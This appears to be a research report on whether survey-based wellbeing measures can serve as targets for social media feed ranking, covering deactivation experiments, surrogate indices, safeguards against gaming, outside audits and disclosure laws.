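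An average can also hide a larger effect on a few people. If a change improves wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations for a tenth of users and does nothing for the rest, the average effect is 0.005. Detecting that would take about 628,000 answers per group. If the company knew in advance which tenth to ask, 6,300 answers per group from that tenth would be enough. Workshop participants disagreed about how common such differences are.

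Outside researchers have tested several rankings for much longer than a typical launch test lasts. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of American desktop users for up to six months around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives, most of which aimed to reduce hostility between political parties. One ranked compassionate and well-reasoned posts higher, and another added news from credible sources.

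| Outcome, average of the five alternatives | Change |
|---|---|
| Hostility between parties | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Reported experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations (worse) |
| General wellbeing | No significant change |
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |

The measure of experiences covered whether people had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been affected negatively or seen content that was bad for the world. The effect on this measure was significant at the 1% level, which implies that the experiment would usually have detected a change of about 0.04. If wellbeing answers were similarly precise, the wellbeing result fits the usual pattern of effects too small to detect. The extension also didn't change the rankings on people's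 phones, so applying the same rankings everywhere might have a larger effect.

A company that judged these rankings by time spent and wellbeing would end up deciding by time spent, because the wellbeing result would not help it choose. X would have a reason to adopt the rankings, and Facebook would have a reason to reject them. On average, people's reported experiences had become slightly worse.

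### What happens when people leave the platform

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) paid a random group of Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. In a comparison of about 1,700 people, an index that included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety improved by 0.09 standard deviations. Answers to brief daily text messages about how people felt also suggested an improvement, but the difference was not significant, so the result depended on the survey even when people stopped using the platform entirely.

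*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger version, which academics and Meta researchers ran before the 2020 presidential election. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and paid a random 27% of each sample to deactivate their accounts for six weeks. The others deactivated for only one week, so that everyone experienced deactivation. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks.

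Emotional state improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who left Facebook and by 0.041 for people who left Instagram. The Instagram result was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for the many other outcomes they had tested. Across both platforms and all three feelings, the average improvement was equivalent to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The average psychological treatment in a large review improved wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations, so leaving Facebook had about 22% of that effect and leaving Instagram about 15%. (The working paper prints these two percentages in the opposite order.)

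These experiments show that surveys can detect small differences in wellbeing under good conditions. In 2020, participants received at least $20 for the final survey, and about nine in ten completed it. But measuring the effect of removing an entire service for five extra weeks took more than 31,000 completed surveys, and even then one of the two results was uncertain. A normal ranking change only reorders posts, so its effect on wellbeing would probably be harder to detect.

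A feed ranked to remove only a platform's harms might help people more than leaving does, because people who leave also lose the platform's benefits. The 2020 participants also spent about three quarters of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, on other apps, so the experiment mostly compared these platforms with their competitors. Participants knew they had deactivated, and both studies took place shortly before an election and included only people willing to deactivate for the money on offer.

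Some groups may have gained more. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs to be replicated, but an average over all users would hide this kind of difference.

These results suggest that raising wellbeing and engagement together may be hard, because some users might visit a feed less if it improved their reported wellbeing. On average, people reported feeling better when they didn't use the service. Several weeks after the 2018 experiment, those who had deactivated Facebook were using its mobile app about 22% less than the others, and about 80% of them agreed that the break had been good for them.

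But the payment people wanted for leaving Facebook suggests something different. In 2018, the median participant wanted $100 to give it up for four weeks. Allcott and colleagues say it isn't entirely clear whether the survey answers or these valuations are the better measure of people's welfare. A company could defensibly cite the valuations as a reason to count visits as well as wellbeing, but its target would then not be independent of engagement.

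### Predicting wellbeing from quick measures

When the outcome that matters is slow or hard to detect, teams use a surrogate, which is a quick measure that predicts it. A surrogate index combines several such measures into one prediction. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes the method, which for wellbeing would work as follows:

1. Collect past data that include both the quick measures, such as visits and video ratings, and people's wellbeing six months later.
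2. Fit a model that predicts the later wellbeing from the quick measures.
3. Run a short test of a new feed and apply the model to everyone in both groups.
4. Treat the difference between the groups' average predictions as the estimated long-term effect.

Suppose past data give this formula for wellbeing on a ten-point scale:

predicted wellbeing = 5 + 0.05 × visits per week + 0.2 × average video rating

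Under the old feed, people make 10 visits a week and rate videos 4.2 out of 5 on average, so their predicted wellbeing is 6.34. Under a new feed, they make 12 visits and rate videos 4.0 on average. Their predicted wellbeing rises to 6.40, although they like the videos less. The team would report a gain in wellbeing that came entirely from extra visits.

That gain may be a case of causal Goodhart. If visits correlate with wellbeing but don't affect it, while ratings do, the new feed has lowered wellbeing by 0.04 points.

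The method relies on two assumptions. Surrogacy means that, once we know a person's quick measures, also knowing which feed they had would not improve our prediction of their later wellbeing. This fails if the new feed keeps people up at night, because neither visits nor ratings record lost sleep. Comparability means that the relationship between the quick measures and later wellbeing is the same in the new test as in the past data. Those data usually come from a time when nobody was trying to raise the index, so Goodhart's law gives us reason to doubt comparability once a team starts choosing changes because they raise it.

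In the worst case, a change improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (2023) gives the example of a streaming service whose loyal subscribers start watching much more while those close to cancelling watch slightly less. The invented figures below show how this could work for 1,000 subscribers.

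| | 800 loyal subscribers | 200 wavering subscribers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours each, before | 10 | 4 | 8.8 |
| Weekly hours each, after | 12 | 3.5 | 10.3 |
| Cancellations, before | 8 | 60 | 68 |
| Cancellations, after | 8 | 72 | 80 |

Average viewing rises by 17%, but cancellations also rise by 18%. Viewing may predict loyalty across subscribers, but the extra viewing comes from people who would have stayed anyway. Similarly, a new feed could raise the average video rating while lowering average wellbeing if it delighted a contented majority and upset a smaller group whose wellbeing was more fragile.

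*Evaluating for the Long Term* (2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts generally favoured simple surrogates that staff can interpret over elaborate indices that are hard to explain. If a company wants to improve a quantity in the long term, the short-term effect on that same quantity is often a hard surrogate to beat. For example, the company would use visits in the first two weeks of a test to predict visits next year.

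Using early measurements of an outcome to predict its later value works much better for retention than for wellbeing. Early visits are easy to record, while an early wellbeing survey needs thousands of answers to detect even an effect of 0.05. Teams could instead learn from past experiments which quick measures predict later wellbeing, but the workshop found that doing this well typically requires a large and representative collection of long experiments. Few platforms have one, and fewer still are likely to have one that recorded wellbeing. The experts concluded that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment. Teams that want a quicker answer will be tempted to base it on engagement, which they can measure precisely.

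### When satisfaction and visits rise together

Dependence on engagement would do little harm if satisfied users were also the ones who came back. There are good reasons to expect this. A company that makes its users miserable should eventually lose them. At the 2024 workshop, several platforms said that at least one of their models of survey answers about individual items correlated with long-term retention. In Meta's test of the question about returning, visits rose slightly and complaints fell. If most improvements are like this, a rule against losing visits would rarely block a worthwhile change.

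The evidence for this view is weaker than its popularity in the industry suggests. The same workshop participants said that not all survey models had this effect, and that it depended on the question's wording and on whether retention was measured in views or sessions. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this. Meta's later test is public, but the researchers had designed its survey question to predict return visits. A rule against losing visits could also have produced some of the agreement in published results.

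Measuring satisfaction separately can add a lot even when it correlates with retention. Suppose the effects of 100 possible changes on satisfaction and on retention have a correlation of 0.5, and both follow a bell curve. Picking the change that is best for retention would yield, on average, half the satisfaction gain of picking the one that is best for satisfaction. A company might reasonably settle for that smaller gain.

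The opposing case is stronger as an argument that feeds still have room for improvement. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, extra time on X came with less hostility between parties, and they conclude that one can't assume every platform has reached the point where it must lose business to provide social benefits. A company could look for changes that improve both before it has to choose between them. But a third measure may still get worse, as participants' experiences did slightly in this experiment.

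Retention measured over a longer period may track satisfaction more closely, but it probably still won't be an accurate measure of it. People who left Facebook for an experiment in 2018 mostly said the break had done them good, yet only 5% still had their accounts deactivated nine weeks after the experiment ended. The rest may have returned out of habit, because of their friends, or because they really enjoyed it, and counting their visits wouldn't show which.

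## Which safeguards make a survey target harder to game?

An organised group, a ranking model and a product team can each raise a survey score without helping users. They do so in different ways, so a safeguard against one may not stop the others.

### Choosing whom to ask

Anyone can like or report a post, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that people can game both engagement and user controls. But platforms usually send surveys to a random sample, so nobody can volunteer to answer.

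Suppose 10,000 supporters of a cause and a million other people view a post. All 10,000 supporters can like it, but if the platform surveys one viewing in a thousand, it will question only about ten supporters, along with about a thousand other viewers.

But random sampling doesn't control who answers the survey. Suppose the supporters make up 1% of the audience and always answer, while only 2% of the others do. If the platform surveys 1,000 people, it receives about 10 answers from supporters and 20 from everyone else, so the supporters supply a third of the answers. Weighting for nonresponse would correct this only if the platform could recognise the supporters as unusually likely to answer. Supporters could also watch the post repeatedly to get more surveys, unless the platform samples people instead of viewings.

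A platform can also require approval from people who usually disagree. Several platforms at the 2024 workshop had measured the diversity of the users who engaged with a post, and participants commonly thought that this diversity correlated with quality. Facebook found in 2020 that comments with politically mixed engagement tended to be of higher quality. X's Community Notes, which adds users' corrections to posts, favours notes with support from both sides of a dispute. A one-sided campaign could fake this support only by recruiting its opponents. But the rule also holds back good posts that matter to only one group.

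These safeguards do not constrain the ranking model. It is trained on honest survey answers, but it then picks the videos with the highest predicted scores from thousands of candidates, which favours videos whose scores it has overestimated.

### Questions the model never trains on

A platform can catch these mistakes by surveying people about the videos that the new ranking promotes. YouTube checks its predictions against survey answers it kept out of training, but a model can pass that test on ordinary videos and still be wrong about the ones it ranks highest. If the model predicts that 80% of viewers will approve of the promoted videos and only 65% do, much of the apparent gain came from prediction error.

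That check still takes the survey question at face value. To test the question as well, a platform could hold a second one back:

1. Write two questions about the same judgement, such as "Was this video worth your time?" and "Would you have been glad to skip this video?"
2. Train the model only on answers to the first.
3. Give the new ranking to a random group and keep a holdout. Ask each surveyed person in both groups one of the two questions, chosen at random.
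4. For each question, compare the two groups' answers.

Suppose the two questions measure the judgement equally well and answers to them correlate at 0.6, close to the correlations between Meta's survey questions. The new ranking raises the score on the trained question by 0.10 standard deviations.

| Gain on the question held back | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | The feed improved the judgement behind both questions |
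| 0.06 | The model selected for everything that raises answers to the trained question, including its quirks |
| 0 | The gain is peculiar to the trained question |

Total failure is fairly easy to detect. Distinguishing a gain of 0 from one of 0.10 takes about 3,100 answers to each question in each group. Distinguishing 0.06 from 0.10 takes about 19,600, so if 2% of people answer, the platform would have to show nearly four million surveys in all.

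About 4 million interruptions is a lot, and critics of surveys reasonably object to the burden. A platform with 100 million users would need to interrupt about 4% of them once, which seems tolerable, but one with a million users would have to interrupt every user about four times.

Two survey questions can also share a flaw, because someone who gives the respectable answer to one will probably give it to the other. A check is more convincing when it uses a different kind of measure, as in two Facebook tests. In 2020 Facebook used predicted answers to "worth your time" in ranking political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12% over 15 days. In 2022 it instead ranked by a prediction of dislike that used people's clicks on the X in the corner of a post, and survey answers improved by 3.3% for "worth your time" and 4.3% for whether posts led to useful political discussions. Cunningham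 and colleagues take both results from internal documents, which don't show whether the gains lasted.

A question held back from training can still become a target if managers use it to decide what to launch. If a team tries 20 changes that do nothing, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear to produce a statistically significant gain on that question. The company could replace the question regularly, but it could then no longer compare scores over time.

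### Holdouts that last a year

Some changes raise a score immediately but cause harm later. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, proposes requiring platforms to run holdouts of at least 12 months and start a new one every year. Users in the holdout group would keep the platform's design as it stood at the start, except for changes meant to prevent immediate harm, such as those reducing suicidal thoughts. The platform would compare these users with everyone else on retention, survey answers and measures of harm or wellbeing, and publish the results.

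A company could rig this comparison by neglecting the old system, which serves the holdout. If engineers stop retraining its models, its recommendations get worse and the new system looks better than it is. Moehring and colleagues therefore want an independent auditor to inspect both systems and check that the holdout resembles the other users.

On a platform with 100 million users, a 1% holdout contains a million people. If 2% of them answer a survey, the 20,000 answers are enough to detect an effect as small as about 0.02 standard deviations, provided the comparison group is much larger. With five million users, the same design could detect only effects of about 0.09 or more, which are larger than ranking changes usually produce.

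Even a large holdout misses the harm creators do by adapting to the new target, because people inside and outside the holdout both see those creators' videos. A new holdout each year measures only that year's changes, so it can't detect flaws the feed already had.

### More measures and less pressure

A second measure prevents only the kinds of gaming it can detect. A misleading health video that pleases viewers will score well on every satisfaction question, so adding expert ratings of accuracy helps more than adding another satisfaction question.

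More measures also mean more false alarms. If a company tracks ten unrelated measures, a harmless change has about a 22% chance of making at least one look significantly worse. Managers could then dismiss real losses as bad luck, so the company should decide beforehand which losses will stop a launch.

A platform can also limit how strongly it optimizes for the survey score, most simply by capping the boost a video can get from it. The Meta system that ranks by people's stated likelihood of returning gives the same fixed boost to every video above a threshold, so a video with a greatly exaggerated prediction gains no more than one just above the threshold. The drawback is that a viewer's lifelong favourite gets no more help than a video they would only quite like.

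Early stopping means raising the survey's weight in steps and stopping when other measures no longer improve. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a feed with four attributes, early stopping would have ended the optimisation near its best point, but only if the designers had some measure of the attributes missing from the target. The right stopping point may also change as creators adapt over time, so a weight that looks safe after two weeks may not be safe after a year.

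A company could instead treat wellbeing as a constraint, maximising something else on condition that wellbeing doesn't fall. A team that has met the condition gains nothing by raising the survey score further, so it has less reason to game the survey, although a team just short of the condition still has a strong reason to do so.

A condition of "no significant fall in wellbeing" is easy to satisfy with a small survey, because 1,000 answers per group would usually miss any fall smaller than about 0.09 standard deviations. If the team must instead rule out a fall of more than 0.02 standard deviations, it needs about 39,000 answers per group, and a survey that is too small counts against the launch. The limit should also apply to the year's changes combined, because fifty launches that each lower wellbeing by 0.01 standard deviations would together lower it by half a standard deviation.

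### Inferring value from one clear signal

Surveys are scarce, so it would help to infer more from behaviour. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) start from one action whose meaning seems clear, which they call the anchor, and use data to infer what other actions mean. They applied the method to three days of data on Twitter notifications that recommended tweets. The anchor was pressing the "See less often" button, which they assumed nobody does on a notification they value.

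The method has five steps:

1. Choose the anchor.
2. Draw a diagram of which actions can lead to which. A user must open a notification, for example, before replying to the tweet.
3. Estimate what people do with notifications they don't value. Milli and colleagues used notifications that Twitter had sent at random, and assumed that users valued none of these and half of the ones an algorithm had chosen.
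4. Calculate how often people press the button on notifications they don't value, depending on what they did first.
5. Use these rates to infer, for any combination of actions, the probability that the user valued the notification. That probability becomes the target.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose people press the button on 4% of the notifications they don't value. If 1,000 notifications lead to a retweet and people press the button on 4 of them, then about 100 were unwanted (4 / 0.04). The other 90% were valued, so a retweet is good evidence of value.

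The calculation goes wrong if the diagram omits a link. People often click on a notification to see what it is before rejecting it. Suppose they press the button on 28 of 1,000 notifications they clicked. If people press it on 4% of the notifications they don't value, 700 of these were unwanted, and a click looks like evidence that a notification was unwanted. But if people who have clicked press it on 8% of the notifications they don't value, only 350 were unwanted, and 65% were valued. Milli and colleagues had this problem with real data. When they added the missing links from clicking and opening to the button, the estimated probability that a user valued a clicked notification rose from 32% to 65%.

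The method needs three further assumptions about the anchor. It must provide information about value whatever else the user did, and it must not cause any of the other actions. Finally, once someone has pressed the button, their earlier actions must add no information about whether they valued the notification.

The estimates for other actions looked plausible, with a 77% probability of value after watching a video, 84% after following a link and 93% after replying. The model also learned that a long spell in the app was strong evidence of value if the user had come in by opening the notification on their phone's home screen (91%), but not if they were already in the app (64%). Fixed weights could not express this difference.

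This target is harder to game in some ways because engineers can keep re-estimating it. If videos start playing automatically, watching one becomes weaker evidence that the user values it, and estimates from new data should give watching less weight. If a misleading headline gets clicks but also makes people press "See less often", clicks will count for less.

The 93% for replies should be treated with caution because there is evidence that people on the same platform often reply to object. If angry repliers rarely press the button, the model will count their replies as signs of value. Users also choose whether to press it, so the method lacks the protection of random sampling. Milli and colleagues suggest checking whether their measure predicts answers to surveys about what people value, but they tested only whether the estimates made sense together.

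### Measurement by outsiders

Platform staff can change the wording or timing of their own surveys, but not of surveys run by outside organizations. The USC Neely Center's *Social Media Index* (2023), for example, uses a nationally representative panel of 1,965 American adults. It asks whether, on each platform, they have recently had an experience that affected them negatively, learned something useful, felt meaningfully connected to someone, or seen content they considered bad for the world. The surveys ran from early 2023 to early 2025, according to the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years*.

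The Psychology of Technology Institute's *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months* reports that the share of people who said they had negative experiences held steady over the first two waves, fell significantly in autumn 2023 and then stayed at the lower level. Unusually high first answers are an unlikely explanation for the fall, because they would normally cause a drop between the first and second waves. Practice effects in later waves or changes in the panel's membership might still have contributed.

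A panel of this size is useful for comparing platforms and spotting large changes, but not for judging a ranking change. If a quarter of the panel uses a platform and 20% of those people report a negative experience, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points. The survey also can't show what caused a change, but it is useful for checking a company's claim that its users' experiences have greatly improved. Moehring and colleagues note that regulators in Britain and Australia already run regular surveys of people's experiences online without needing data from the platforms.

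Outsiders can also run experiments. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which produced the study by Stray and colleagues, began as a competition with $60,000 in prizes. Experts judged the entries, which supplied three of the five rankings tested. A browser extension intercepted the top 30 to 50 items each platform was about to show and sent them to the researchers' server, which returned an altered feed.

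| Ranking | What it changed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned | Researchers |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | Researchers |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of either party | Competition |
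| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Competition |
| Add News | Inserted news on the user's interests from 95 credible, politically varied sources | Competition |

The results for individual rankings show why a second measure is useful. "Add News" reduced hostility between the parties by 0.044 standard deviations and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" reduced it by 0.042, so a company that looked only at hostility would have no reason to prefer either. But "Add News" also worsened people's reported experiences by 0.068 standard deviations on an index made from the Neely Center's four questions, while the other ranking had no significant effect on that index.

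Stray and colleagues chose ten main outcomes in advance, which prevents researchers from highlighting whichever measure happened to improve. Some data were still missing because only 3,739 people completed the final survey. The researchers found no significant differences between those who dropped out and those who stayed, but the two groups may have differed in ways the study didn't measure.

In their 2024 call for entries, Stray and colleagues estimated that recruiting and paying participants would cost about $50,000 per ranking, which is cheap for a regulator or a foundation. But only the platform can test a ranking on people's phones or learn how creators would respond to it. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes a collaboration in which Meta staff and outside researchers made Facebook's feed respond to volunteers' feedback over several months, but its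 published summary gives no results.

### What platforms have to disclose

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommenders. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must also offer a recommender that doesn't use profiling, reduce systemic risks and undergo independent audits. When Moehring and colleagues reviewed the disclosures in March 2025, only TikTok and Snap gave any information about how they weighted signals. No platform disclosed how it judged the success of its recommenders or the teams behind them. A company could therefore tie bonuses to a survey score without outsiders knowing.

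At that time, the European Commission had opened several inquiries into recommenders but had not concluded any. It has since used concepts from *Better Feeds* in its guidelines on protecting minors, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

Moehring and colleagues propose requiring platforms to publish their data sources, their measures of long-term value to users and the measures they use to evaluate product teams. Auditors would check the product-team measures, because a company could easily publish one set of goals and reward staff for another. They suggest publishing only which quarter of the range the weight on each user action falls in, partly to protect trade secrets. A list based on raw weights could mislead, because a large weight may only make up for an action's rarity, as with user reports of posts on X.

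A Minnesota statute goes further by requiring platforms to explain how they assess the quality of content and users' expressed preferences, and how much weight these assessments get in ranking. The statute, which appears with later amendments in the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138*, also requires platforms to describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users, including its effect on how much people viewed content that they call low quality or say they don't want. That would expose many cases where a company launched a change despite evidence that users disliked the result. But a platform that rarely asks users what they want would have less to report, so the law might discourage platforms from asking.

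The law was due to take effect in July 2025. NetChoice (2025), a trade group for internet companies, sued on June 30, arguing that the law compels speech, exposes trade secrets and lets the state pressure companies over how they select content. Keith Ellison, the state's attorney general, replied in the Star Tribune's *‘Speech-police regime’* that companies had tested addictive algorithms on Minnesotans "effectively in secret". MediaPost reported that his office agreed not to enforce the law against NetChoice's members until the court rules on an injunction. In July 2026, NetChoice's page on the case still listed nothing after the original complaint, so the largest companies may not yet have had to comply.

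The 2026 amendments also bar platforms from showing children aged 15 or under a feed ranked using their personal information, apart from posts by accounts they have chosen to follow. That would rule out a personalised feed trained on children's survey answers as well as one trained on their clicks. Moehring and colleagues prefer to let platforms personalise minors' feeds if the platforms can show they are optimising for long-term value, and to require non-personalised feeds only when they can't.

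The common objection that disclosure helps people game the system applies more to clicks than to surveys, because a creator who knows that survey answers count still can't choose who receives the survey. It does apply strongly to questions that the company holds back as a check, since staff or creators who know them can work towards them. A company could show these questions to an auditor and publish them only after it has stopped using them.

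### Who decides what counts as wellbeing?

A survey target also depends on who writes the questions. Moehring and colleagues define long-term value as users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences" and let each platform decide how to measure them. This keeps the government from defining a good life, but gives much of that power to the company. They suggest that independent surveys of regret could show when a company's measure is wrong, and that small groups of users could deliberate at length about what the feed should aim for.

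Whoever sets the default decides for most users, even on a platform with plenty of choice, because few people change the settings. Most platforms at the 2024 workshop said that only a few percent of users touched any ranking control other than following accounts. In a 2021 Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues quote from a court case, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

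People have very different ideas of a good life, but a company can reduce the disagreement by choosing a narrower target. Hardly anyone thinks strangers should be able to pester teenagers, for example, and platforms have found specific harms like this easier to reduce. However, a list of specific harms will miss whatever its writers didn't foresee, so general questions about people's lives are still worth asking, even if no team is responsible for improving the scores.
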